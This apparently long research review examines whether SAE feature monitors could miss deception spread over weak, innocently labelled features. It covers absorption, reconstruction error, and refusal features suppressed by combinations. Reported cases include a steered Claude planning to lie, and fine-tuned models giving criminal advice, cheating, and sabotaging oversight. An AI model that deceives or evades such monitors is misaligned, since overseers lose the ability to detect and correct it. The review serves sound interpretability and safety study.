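Researchers have identified several ways that SAE training can spread a concept over features with unrelated labels, even when the model represents that concept with a single direction.

In absorption, a specific feature partly replaces a general one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) demonstrated this first with artificial data. The researchers trained an SAE with four features on data containing four concepts, whose directions were at right angles to each other. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made concept 1 occur only when concept 0 was present, just as "short" occurs only when "starts with S" is true. After this change, the SAE's feature for concept 0 did not activate when concept 1 was present, and the direction of its feature for concept 1 combined both concepts.

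The training penalty favours this merger for the same reason it favours a dedicated deception feature over two harmless ones. When both concepts are present at strength 1, a single feature midway between them reconstructs the vector perfectly with an activation of √2 (about 1.41), while two separate features need activations that total 2.

The same thing happens in real models. An SAE for Gemma-2-2b has a feature that is active on most tokens starting with S, but not on the token "short". A different feature, which responds to variants of the word "short", is active there instead. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a probe uses to recognise an initial S, about a fifth of the first feature's cosine. But it is about five times as active on this token as the first feature is on others, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. Removing the "short"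 feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S when it was asked for the word's first letter. After the researchers took out the part of the feature along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

This result shows that a feature with an innocent and accurate label can carry a second concept that the model uses. A deception feature could have similar gaps, and Chanin and colleagues list deceptive behaviour as a case where they would matter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not seem enough to prevent it. But the example involves one strongly active feature, so it supports neither the strict claim nor the claim that a combination is needed. It mainly shows that monitoring a single deception feature could miss cases where the model represents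 deception.

When training allows too few active features per token, SAEs can also merge concepts that merely tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with five artificial concepts, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. Concept 0 was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE that could use an average of two features per token learned all five concepts correctly. When the average was limited to 1.8, the features for the other four concepts each included a bit of concept 0. When the researchers made the correlations negative, those four features included a negative amount of concept 0 instead.

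The merged features are wrong, but they reconstruct the data better. In a larger test with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed only five active features. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the 50 correct directions that was also limited to five at a time. With so few features available, each one can reduce the error by partly including concepts that usually occur with its own. Every feature in the trained SAE was mixed in this way. Allowing too many active features also caused mixing, though many features remained correct.

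In tests on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the best setting seemed to be around 200 active features per token at the layers examined. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100, even for larger models, so small unlabelled contributions from other concepts may be common in the dictionaries researchers use. This makes it more plausible that harmless features could add up to something their labels don't mention, but it also suggests that the dictionary may be at fault.

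A concept with no feature of its own can produce exactly the pattern that the LessWrong comment described. Suppose that a dictionary has no feature for deception, but has one for refund policies and another for apologies, and that both have absorbed a little deception from their training examples. Let the third coordinate stand for deception, with these directions:

d₁ = (0.954, 0, 0.3) for refund policies

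d₂ = (0, 0.954, 0.3) for apologies

When a token has deception at strength 5 and nothing else, the model's state is (0, 0, 5). If the SAE measures each feature along its own direction, the two harmless features each activate at 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. If each has a maximum of 15, that is a tenth of its full strength. An auditor would see only weak activity in these two features, even though the model has a clear direction for deception.

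The same example shows how poor such a representation can be. The two activations rebuild the vector as (1.43, 1.43, 0.9), which recovers only 0.9 of the 5 units of deception and leaves the other 4.1 in the reconstruction error. Weak activations of this kind would be a sign of deception elsewhere in the state, and removing them would leave most of that deception in place.

Large dictionaries lack features for many concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often the concept appeared in the data. That SAE had about 12 million features that ever activated, and a concept that occurred about once in 12 million tokens had a 50% chance of having its own. The researchers pointed out that other features could together identify a concept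 that lacks its own, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would for New York City.

Strategic deception might be rare enough in ordinary text to fall below such a threshold. Huben's former co-author suggested addressing this by training the SAE on many texts that contain the concept. His team had trained one on chess data alone, and all its features were about chess. If one deception feature replaced a group of weak, harmless features after such training, the original pattern would have been an artifact of the first SAE's dictionary.

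The list of active features depends on the type of SAE. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines features that are active for a noun but switch off when the prompt adds compatible adjectives. It separates features whose input is near zero, which suggests weak alignment with the model's state, from those with a strongly negative input, which suggests active suppression. Top-k SAEs, however, keep a fixed number of features, k, active on every token, so when a new feature becomes active, another has to switch off. A weak feature can disappear from an auditor's list because a stronger one has displaced it, even if the model's state along the weak feature's direction has not changed.

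### Removing weak activations

*Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* was an early test of whether weak activations matter. It compared four cut-offs on Pythia-70M. Each test set the weakest activations to zero, replaced the model's state at layer 3 with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the loss on text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A single cut-off for all features worked best. It removed about half of the active features on an average token and raised the loss by about 0.08, so the probability of the correct token fell by about 8% on a typical prediction.

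If the SAE were using weak activations to copy noise in the model's state, a possibility raised in the post, removing them should have worsened the reconstruction but not the predictions. Both got worse, so the weak activations contained something that the model used. The effect was small for half of all active features, which fits the view that a weak activation usually matters less than a strong one. Templeton and colleagues reported that rounding small activations to zero made features more specific without adding much reconstruction error. But reconstruction error measures distance, so it doesn't show whether the discarded part affected the model's behaviour.

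Ordinary SAE training weakens small activations before anyone removes them. Consider one feature with a true strength of g. Training chooses an activation a to minimise the squared error plus a penalty of c per unit of activation:

(g − a)² + c·a

The minimum is at a = g − c/2, or at zero if g is smaller than c/2. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every activation, which hardly affects strong ones but can erase weak ones. With c = 0.8, a strength of 10 becomes 9.6, a strength of 1 becomes 0.6, and a strength of 0.4 or less becomes zero.

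This could hide the effect in the summation example from the section on theory, where sixteen features at strength 1 added 4 units along the deception direction w, and later layers produced deception when the total exceeded 3. With c = 0.8, the SAE assigns each of the sixteen a strength of 0.6, so its reconstruction contains only 2.4 units along w, and the other 1.6 are in the reconstruction error. If an experimenter ran the model on the reconstruction, the deception would stop even with no features removed, because 2.4 is below the threshold.

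Newer types of SAE were designed partly to correct this shrinkage. Cunningham and Conerly confirmed that two of them, gated and top-k SAEs, gave better reconstructions than the standard type for the same number of active features. JumpReLU SAEs, another widely used type, leave activations above a threshold unchanged and set those below it to zero. These methods represent moderate activations more accurately, but top-k and JumpReLU SAEs still discard the weakest ones by design. The newer types also tend to have more features that fire often. In Cunningham and Conerly's comparison, a standard SAE had 360 features that were active on more than one token in 1,000, while a gated SAE with about the same number of active features per token had 4,998. A top-k SAE with 100 active features per token had dozens of features that fired on more than a tenth of all tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable.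 Quirke and colleagues found a similar side effect with binary activations.

Activation strength is also an imperfect guide to a feature's effect. In one example from Templeton and colleagues, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed the output most, although they stated that the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour. A less active feature can affect the next word more than a very active one if later layers are more sensitive to its direction.

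*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports a much larger contrast between features of similar strength. The experimenters selected features that recurred across prompts for a task and removed them together at the last token of the prompt. In one case, removing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing random sets of nine, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left it at 93.6% on average. The result is not specific to weak activations, but it means that even many harmless removals cannot show that every set of equally weak features is harmless.

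Rare behaviours are especially hard to detect from average loss. Suppose that a group of weak activations controls deception on one token in 10,000, and that removing them raises the loss by 5 on those tokens and nowhere else. The average loss then rises by 0.0005, which is 160 times smaller than the increase in the Pythia-70M experiment, and few researchers would notice it. Pythia-70M is also too small for much strategic deception, so its average loss on ordinary text is weak evidence about whether weak activations could support such deception in a larger model.

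Researchers also cannot predict the effect of removing features together by adding up the losses from separate removals. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides each feature's contribution into a part along one dominant direction in the model's state and a part perpendicular to it. Removing both parts for a whole cluster of features raised the loss by 5.65. Removing only the parts along the dominant direction raised it by 4.43, and removing only the perpendicular parts raised it by 1.98, for a total of 6.41. The mismatch arises partly because loss is a nonlinear measure, so it does not by itself prove that the model computes a conjunction.

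### Small changes in GPT-2

The experiments on activation plateaus tested how far a model's state can move before the output changes. They used GPT-2 Small, whose state at each layer has 768 numbers, and passages of ten tokens. The experimenter moved the last token's state at an early layer in a random direction, then measured how much the model's predictions for the next token changed. For comparison, he made the same changes to randomly drawn artificial states.

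Real states were much more stable than artificial ones. Rotating a real state while keeping its length constant barely changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees. A rotation of that size moves the end of the vector by about two-thirds of its length. Artificial states had no such stable range. The error-correction argument predicts this difference.

But random directions are a poor substitute for features. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with any given feature, so a random change of length 10 moves the state by about 0.4 along that feature. Such a change may have little effect on the model because it is spread thinly over many directions. The sixteen weak features in the summation example, by contrast, move the state by 4 units along a single direction that later layers respond to.

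The same researcher also moved states towards other real states, a change that should involve a couple of hundred features. These moves altered the output sooner than random moves of the same size. If that result held, it would suggest that GPT-2's output is more sensitive to combinations that resemble real activity. But he became less confident in the result later in 2024, after follow-up work suggested that differences in the baseline might explain much of the effect.

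The experimenter and one commenter also disagreed about what the plateaus mean. The commenter argued that any model that behaves sensibly on ordinary inputs and represents concepts as directions would show similar results, whether or not it uses superposition. The experimenter still thought some form of error correction was needed to explain the plateaus, but agreed it need not be the kind the theory predicts. He also acknowledged that the plateaus might only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unusual states. The experiments therefore make it somewhat more likely that isolated weak activations do nothing. They provide little evidence about coordinated groups of weak activations, and they measured changes to next-token predictions in general, without testing for errors or false statements.

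### What the reconstruction error contains

A harmful behaviour might also depend on the reconstruction error, which an auditor who examines only features, whether strong or weak, never sees.

The reconstruction error affects how well models predict text. In an early experiment on Pythia-70M, replacing the state at layer 2 with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 25 to 40. The loss therefore rose by about 0.47, nearly six times the increase from removing the weaker half of the active features at layer 3. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different SAEs, but it suggests that the reconstruction error can affect the model's predictions more than the weak activations do.

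Some of the error consists of weak activations that the training penalty has shrunk or erased, but this seems to be a minor part. In SAEs trained on every layer of Pythia-70M, rescaling the features to undo the shrinkage recovered about 16% of the lost perplexity on average. The rest of the error may include concepts that have no feature, as in the example with refund policies and apologies, and structure that a sum of directions cannot express. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a 2024 study by Engels, Riggs and Tegmark which found that SAE errors may be partly nonlinear. A larger dictionary might not capture the nonlinear part.

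More recently, *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) also found structure outside the features while studying why a model's activations remain similar from one token to later ones. Features that stay active over many tokens explained much of this similarity, and removing them reduced it. Removing every active feature still left some similarity, as expected from an imperfect reconstruction. Similarity over time is not a harmful behaviour, but removing all the features an SAE detects might likewise leave some of the signal relevant to deception in place.

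How an experimenter treats the error can therefore determine the result. One method runs the model on the reconstruction alone, which discards the error and may change the behaviour before the test begins. The other removes the chosen features and then adds the original error back, as Chanin and colleagues did in their work on absorption. This keeps the model's normal behaviour intact, but it can also preserve the harmful signal. If the penalty in the sixteen-feature example is c = 1.6, each SAE activation is 0.2 instead of 1. Together the features account for only 0.8 of the 4 units along w, and the error contains the other 3.2. Setting all sixteen to zero and restoring the error would leave those 3.2 units in place, which is above the threshold of 3. The model would still deceive, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the sixteen features were not involved.

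## Experiments on features labelled as deception or error

If a feature labelled as deception or code errors controls the corresponding behaviour, there is no need to look for a hidden combination of harmless features. Several research groups have found such labelled features and changed models' behaviour by turning them up or down. These results are the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, but most of the experiments pushed features well beyond their normal strength, and the labelled features rarely accounted for all of the behaviour.

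### Anthropic's code-error feature

The code-error feature that Huben praised comes from the smallest of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They noticed it activating on a short Python function that misspells the variable "right" as "rihgt". It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, so "code error" seems a fair description of what activates it.

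To test whether the feature also affects the model's output, the researchers clamped it, fixing its activation at a chosen value whatever the input. With the feature at three times its maximum, the model predicted an error message for correct code that adds 1 and 2. At minus five times its maximum, the model predicted 3 for the misspelled version, as if the bug were absent. With the same clamping, when the prompt ended with a marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function without the misspelling, although this depended on the details of the prompt.

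Clamping a feature to minus five times its maximum does much more than remove it, so the prediction of 3 may be compatible with the hypothesis, although the two seemed hard to reconcile in the LessWrong exchange. Suppose the code-error feature has a maximum of 10 and an activation of 8 on the misspelling, while a group of harmless features adds another 6 units along the same direction. Ablating the code-error feature would leave those 6 units in place, and the model might still predict an error. Clamping it to −50 would bring the total to −44, far outweighing the harmless group's contribution. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses this direction, but not how much of the error signal normally comes from the labelled feature.

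These tests also involved errors in code that the model was reading, whereas the LessWrong comment was about code that it writes. Two other features are closer to that case, and each was accurately labelled and enough on its own to produce harmful code. With a feature for unsafe code set to five times its maximum, the model wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text and never released the memory. Without the intervention, it did both correctly. A feature for backdoors made the model write a program that opened a network port to outside input, with variable names such as "socket_backdoor".

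Templeton and colleagues presented these results as individual examples, which don't show how often the interventions work. They suspected that many features represent different kinds of coding error, and thought the model quite likely had orders of magnitude more features than their dictionaries contained. An auditor who monitored only the code-error feature could therefore miss some errors, even if every kind of error had its own direction.

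### Secrecy, inner conflict and honesty

The same SAEs have features for manipulation, treacherous turns and secrecy. When the researchers clamped the secrecy feature to five times its maximum activation, the model reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and there it planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. This is closer to deception than the code examples are to everyday programming mistakes, because the model's written reasoning included an intention to mislead.

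Templeton and colleagues also studied a false statement that Claude made without any intervention. They asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so. A language model cannot do this on request, because the word remains in the text it is processing. Just before the answer, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer.

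The inner-conflict feature probably wasn't causing the false statement, since turning it up made the model more honest. It is therefore probably not an example of what the LessWrong commenter had in mind, although it was active before the statement and its label mentions nothing deceptive. The experiment found two ways to correct the statement but didn't identify which features had produced it. The cause could have been a deception feature, a group of harmless features or a habit of agreeing to requests.

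### Why one route does not rule out others

Turning a feature up can show that it is sufficient for a behaviour at the strength tested, but not that the behaviour normally arises that way. In an extreme example, Templeton and colleagues turned a feature for hatred and slurs up to twenty times its maximum, which made Claude write racist abuse. They cautioned that this did not mean the model would say such things in normal operation, and compared the intervention to forcing the model to do something it had been trained to resist.

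Turning a feature off can show that it is necessary, but only on the prompts tested. Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers, 80 because of a labelled deception feature and 20 because of a combination of harmless ones. Turning up the labelled feature would produce deception, and turning it off would stop the 80. An experimenter who tested only prompts on which the feature was active would see all the deception stop and would miss the other 20. The experimenter would have to start from deceptive answers to find those, including answers where no labelled deception feature is active.

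Most of the studies selected features partly by their labels and then tested whether those features affected behaviour. This method cannot find a group of features whose labels all look irrelevant. It can also fail when the labels look relevant. In the Secret Agenda study, steering with deception features did not prevent lying. Templeton and colleagues noted that their results might change if an SAE grouped fine-grained concepts about dishonesty into features differently, though they had seen no evidence of this.

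### Keeping a secret in Qwen3-4B

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) measured the effect of labelled features in Qwen3-4B, an openly available model with 4 billion parameters, over many prompts. They used transcoders, which are related to SAEs but reproduce what a layer computes, so researchers can trace how features in one layer influence features in later ones.

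Each of the 100 prompts contained a secret string of characters, an instruction to keep it hidden, and a request for it. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if the model withheld the string. To find features, they started at words such as "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompt and traced their influence towards the output, noting features whose labels suggested secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept a feature if steering it changed an answer from withholding the string to revealing it, or the reverse. The resulting list has 112 entries, at least four of which are repeats.

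To steer a feature, the researchers added or subtracted five times its current activation, so a feature at 2 would go to 12 or −8. They steered the ten features that appeared on the most prompts, each on 55 to 95 of the 100. They also tested a pair from that group, "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", because each fed into six of the ten features, compared with an average of 1.6. For comparison, they tested all 28 pairs of the other eight features.

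| Features steered | Turned down: withheld answers that the model then revealed | Turned up: revealed answers that the model then withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most common features | 100% | 21% |
| "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" | 100% | 17.3% |
| Other pairs, on average | 45.8% | 3.7% |

Turning down two features with obvious labels thus stopped the behaviour on every prompt where it occurred. If all deception worked like this, an auditor would have little reason to search for combinations of individually harmless features. But this study, like *Cyclic Ablation*, counts a model as deceptive when it is merely following instructions, and even the reply "I can't share that" would qualify.

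The selection of features also made success likely. Every feature on the list had already changed at least one answer when steered on the type of prompt used in the final test. The control groups came from the same list, so the comparison shows that the most common secrecy features matter more than less common ones, but not how much unrelated features would have changed the answers at the same strength.

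Turning the features up had a much less consistent effect. It made the model withhold only 21% of the answers it had previously revealed, and reveal half of those it had previously withheld. Features that simply represented a tendency to deceive should not have this effect. They may instead represent the instruction to keep the string secret. Pushing them far below zero would then erase the instruction, so the model would answer the question, while pushing them far above their usual level might distort the instruction instead of strengthening it. The study used only one steering strength, so it cannot show whether a smaller increase would have worked better.

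Only two entries on the list mention deception by name. The ten most common features include "negation", "data privacy" and "masking or delays", which an auditor looking for deception could easily overlook. These features do not meet the definition of benign, because steering each one alone changed an answer, but they suggest that features with ordinary labels are involved in withholding information.

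The result for the pair also doesn't show whether the two features interact. Lim and colleagues compared the pair with other pairs but not with either feature alone, so the 100% could come from the features' separate effects adding up or from an effect that requires both. The study recorded how often the features were active but not how strong the activations were relative to their maximum, so it provides no evidence on whether weak activations were involved.

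### Misaligned persona features

Research on emergent misalignment has tested labelled features against a wider range of harmful behaviour. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), for example, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly, the model's suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

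The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer and compared the features' average activations before and after training the model on bad examples. They steered the original model separately with each of the 1,000 features whose activations had increased the most, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

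The most effective feature, labelled "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down reduced such answers in the models trained on bad examples. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that turning it down almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

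The increase in the toxic-persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the standard misalignment test detected any problem. OpenAI also trained a model to cheat on programming tasks. That model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and the feature was more active in it, but it still scored zero on the standard test. These results are encouraging for auditors who monitor labelled features, because they make it less likely that such behaviour usually occurs without activating any obviously relevant feature.

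But the toxic-persona feature did not account for all the misbehaviour. Turning it up made the model recommend more illegal actions without making it less accurate, whereas turning up a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Wang and colleagues scored the models on several kinds of misbehaviour, and none of the models trained on bad examples matched the profile produced by steering any single feature. Several features acting together might explain these profiles, although the researchers steered only one at a time. An auditor could easily recognise such a combination if the contributing features have labels such as "toxic persona" and "sarcastic advice".

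Some of the ten features had much more innocent labels, including "first person narrative", "understatement" and "misc. fiction/narration". The understatement feature tended to become active in models trained on subtly wrong advice, which is closer to quiet deception than a cartoon villain is. Steering with such a feature alone could cause misaligned answers, so it isn't benign by the definition used here, but you couldn't tell that from its label. This somewhat supports the mislabelling explanation, though the steering was much stronger than the weak activations in the LessWrong comment.

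An independent study in two smaller models used ablation, which is a better test of whether the features are necessary. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, chose ten features in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with descriptions such as manipulation, scams and fictional villains. They set all ten to zero at a single layer in models they had trained on bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell significantly and the answers stayed coherent, but some misalignment remained. They concluded that the features "do not capture the full story". The remaining misalignment could come from other labelled features, other layers, the reconstruction error or harmless features in combination, and the experiment does not show which.

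Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the steering experiments in four open models and selected 126 features whose descriptions seemed relevant. Turning up one of them, labelled "harmful jailbreak persona", made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on bad examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most effective feature reached only 16%, less than training did. Overall, 25 of the 126 features (20%) caused misalignment while keeping the answers coherent.

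As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with 50 randomly chosen features each. They drew these from the 200 features that had increased most during training on bad examples, so training had affected the controls too. At the most effective setting that kept answers coherent, the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the features chosen by description. Labels therefore seem to be a useful guide to what a feature does when it acts alone, which counts against the idea that misleading labels are common among the features that matter most.

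In the same study, narrow training on either good or bad examples changed the average activation of between 7% and 27% of all features, or thousands in each model. A small fraction of features accounted for most of the total change. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases or decreases had descriptions unrelated to alignment, such as the structure of a conversation or the presence of particular words. Vetter and colleagues steered with one feature at a time, so their control shows only that such features are usually harmless individually. Testing whether the changes together cause harm would require changing many of these features at once.

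A feature can produce bad behaviour in an aligned model without being the main cause of similar behaviour in a misaligned one. The researchers turned down the features that most effectively caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2, but this did not consistently remove it from the misaligned models. Turning down a different Gemma 2 feature, labelled "megalomaniacal declarations", reduced misalignment to about 1% whichever subject the bad examples had covered.

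### Protective features that switch off

Harmful behaviour may also depend on a feature that should be active but isn't. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the 1,000 GPT-4o features whose activations fell the most after training on bad advice. Many of the features that could reverse misalignment had mundane labels, such as "explanatory content", "lifestyle advice" and "formal documentation".

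The feature whose activation fell the most is strongly active at the marker that begins each assistant reply, and it seems to represent the model's usual helpful persona. Turning it back up reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, and incoherent answers also stayed below 1%. Vetter and colleagues found similar effects in smaller models. In Gemma 2, turning up a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut the misalignment caused by bad medical advice from 27.5% to 1.25%.

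When OpenAI turned down many of the most effective protective features in the original GPT-4o, this did little to make the model misaligned. The researchers therefore distinguished features that drive misalignment from those that protect against it. Losing the protection may matter only when something else is pushing the model towards bad behaviour. The combination would then be an active harmful feature and an inactive harmless one, and the auditor could still find the harmful feature by its suspicious label.

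A protective feature can also fail without any harmful feature becoming active. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) studied features that help models refuse harmful requests. Such a feature may be inactive because the request doesn't call for it, or because other active features are suppressing it. A list of active features looks the same in both cases.

Swain and Dutta found that, in five open models, switching off a single protective feature often turned a refusal into compliance. They also strengthened the features that were suppressing a protective feature, without changing the prompt. This weakened the protective feature, and the model complied with harmful requests more often. Strengthening randomly chosen features had a much smaller effect. Turning one protective feature back on rarely restored the refusal, which suggests that several features contribute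 to refusal.

This mechanism could let harmless features combine in a way the original comment did not mention. Suppose a request gives a protective feature an input of 5, and ten harmless features each subtract 0.6. Any one of them alone would lower the input to 4.4, leaving the protective feature active. All ten together would lower it to −1, switching the feature off. No group of features would have added up to a harmful direction, and an auditor would see ten ordinary labels and no warning.

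The experiments support the general mechanism more than this particular example. Swain and Dutta strengthened all the suppressing features at once, so the results don't show whether each feature would have been harmless alone or whether weak activations would have been enough. They measured compliance with harmful requests. A feature that normally keeps a model honest might fail in the same way, but testing that would require prompts on which the model makes false statements.

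## Experiments that change several harmless features at once

To show that individually harmless features cause harm together, an experimenter has to test them separately and together on the same prompts. A few recent studies make comparisons like this, but none measured deception or errors in code, and none focused on weak activations, so they mainly provide evidence about how features combine in general.

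### Keeping and removing sixteen features

The most systematic of these studies is *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, by Ma, Mei and Sala. For each prompt, they took the 16 SAE features with the highest activations at one layer and one token, then removed different subsets of them while holding the rest of the model's state fixed. This fixed state included the reconstruction error, so with all 16 features kept, the model behaves exactly as it normally does. They recorded a graded score, usually how strongly the model preferred the right next word to a wrong one.

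Sixteen features have 65,536 possible subsets. The researchers sampled 384 for each prompt, giving each feature an even chance of being in or out. They used 256 of these to fit two simple models of the score, and the other 128 to test the models' predictions. The first model has only separate effects:

score ≈ θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θ₁₆s₁₆

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i is kept and 0 if it is removed, and θᵢ is that feature's own effect. The second model adds a term θᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ for each of the 120 pairs of features. This term is zero unless both features are present.

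Their measure of interaction, the SAE additivity residual or SAR₁, is the share of the variation in the score that separate effects can't explain:

SAR₁ = (mean squared error of the best separate-effects model) / (variance of the score)

A value of 0 means that the features' effects add up exactly. The highest possible value is 1.

In the simplest case, a pure conjunction, the score is 1 when features A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. The best separate-effects model is −0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B.

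| Features present | Score | Best prediction from separate effects | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| A only | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| B only | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The mean squared error is 0.0625. The average score is 0.25 and its variance is 0.1875, so SAR₁ is 0.0625/0.1875, or one third. Separate effects statistically account for two thirds of the variation, even though neither feature has any effect without the other.

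SAR₁ is much lower when the interaction is less extreme. If the four scores are 0, 1, 1 and 3, the joint effect is 50% larger than the sum of the separate effects. The mean squared error is still 0.0625, but the variance is now 1.1875, so SAR₁ is only 0.053. A small SAR₁ therefore doesn't mean the interactions are equally small.

### How far separate effects go

Ma, Mei and Sala tested six behaviours in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The behaviours were copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, completing a factual statement, identifying the indirect object of a sentence and comparing two numbers. Across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the typical SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so separate effects explained between about 92% and 98% of the variation. The method itself doesn't seem to create interactions, because SAR₁ was zero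 to within rounding error when the researchers replaced the later layers with a plain weighted sum.

Adding pairs improved the predictions in all 18 settings. The researchers ranked the held-out subsets by predicted score and measured the correlation with the true ranking, where 1 means the two orders are identical. The average correlation rose from 0.9782 with separate effects to 0.9959 with pairs. Replacing the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen groups of three gave worse rankings in every setting, so the improvement was not just a result of giving the model more terms to fit.

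Those correlations are already high, so including pairs improves them only slightly, but for some purposes errors in direction matter more. Depending on the setting, the separate-effects model got the direction of the change wrong for 5% to 13% of the held-out subsets, predicting that a removal would raise the score when it lowered it, or the reverse. Including pairs reduced the average error rate from about 9% to 5%. An auditor who had measured each of the 16 features separately and without error would still sometimes misjudge their combined effect.

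Interactions were stronger at earlier layers, where more computation remains. SAR₁ was lower at the latest layer tested than at the earliest in eight of nine comparisons. For name copying in Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.18 at layer 8 to 0.02 at layer 24. The highest typical value was 0.32, for comparing numbers at layer 8 of Llama-3.1 8B, which is about what a pure conjunction of two features would give. A search for harmful conjunctions would therefore have more interactions to examine if it started in the early or middle layers.

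SAR₁ also tended to grow with the number of features in the group. In the smaller Gemma-3 1B, going from six features to 20 raised it from 0.046 to 0.087 on number comparison and from 0.021 to 0.032 on name copying. These increases are modest, but the strict claim is most plausible for large groups, and 20 features is a small fraction of those active on a typical token.

One control supports studying features individually. The researchers replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that had the same total, then repeated the experiment. SAR₁ was higher for the mixtures in all 18 settings. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it was 0.120 for the mixtures and 0.022 for the features. The effects of SAE features are therefore closer to additive than the effects of arbitrary directions.

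### What the residual can miss

These results are evidence against conjunctions dominating ordinary behaviour, but weaker evidence against rare harmful conjunctions. An effect that requires n particular features appears in only one subset in 2ⁿ. If it needed eight particular features of the 16, about one or two of the 384 sampled subsets would contain them all. If it needed all 16, the chance of sampling the one subset that contains them all would be less than 1%. A model fitted to such a sample could predict nearly every score correctly and still miss the harmful behaviour.

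SAR₁ also doesn't distinguish reinforcement from redundancy, because it squares the errors. Suppose the score is 1 when A, B or both are present, and 0 when both are missing. Each feature can then substitute for the other, which is nearly the opposite of needing both, but SAR₁ is again one third. The pair terms that improved the rankings might therefore partly reflect redundant features.

The choice of features limits what the study says about weak activations. The researchers selected the most active features on each token, so the weakest ones stayed in place in every condition, as part of the fixed background. (An activation can rank among the top 16 on a token and still be low for that particular feature, but the study doesn't compare activations with each feature's own maximum.)

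Its closest test of weak activations is the halving test from the section on theory, which lowered SAR₁ in eight of nine settings. If the scaling argument holds, reducing the contributions to a tenth should cut SAR₁ to about a hundredth, for example from 0.05 to 0.0005. The exceptions would be cases near a threshold, and an average over ordinary prompts could easily hide them.

The six behaviours are short, familiar tasks scored on a single word, and none involves a model misleading anyone or making a mistake that serves some purpose. Completing factual statements is the closest to the errors that concern an auditor. SAR₁ was higher for this task than for name copying or verb agreement in all three models, but the difference was small, and the study did not examine what makes a model give a false completion.

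Features' effects were much less additive when the researchers added the features artificially. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and tried 1,024 combinations on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions. Adding up the directions' separate effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39%. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings of the combinations rose from 0.59 to 0.78 when pairs were included.

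Several differences from the main experiment could explain the change. Adding a direction at layer 12 alters the state that every later direction is added to. Accuracy also counts each answer as either right or wrong, which can make additive effects look like a conjunction. The pair terms were also unreliable for individual subjects, and made predictions worse in five of the 14, including law. Still, anyone steering a model with many features at once cannot safely predict the result from tests of each feature alone.

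### Suppressing three features together

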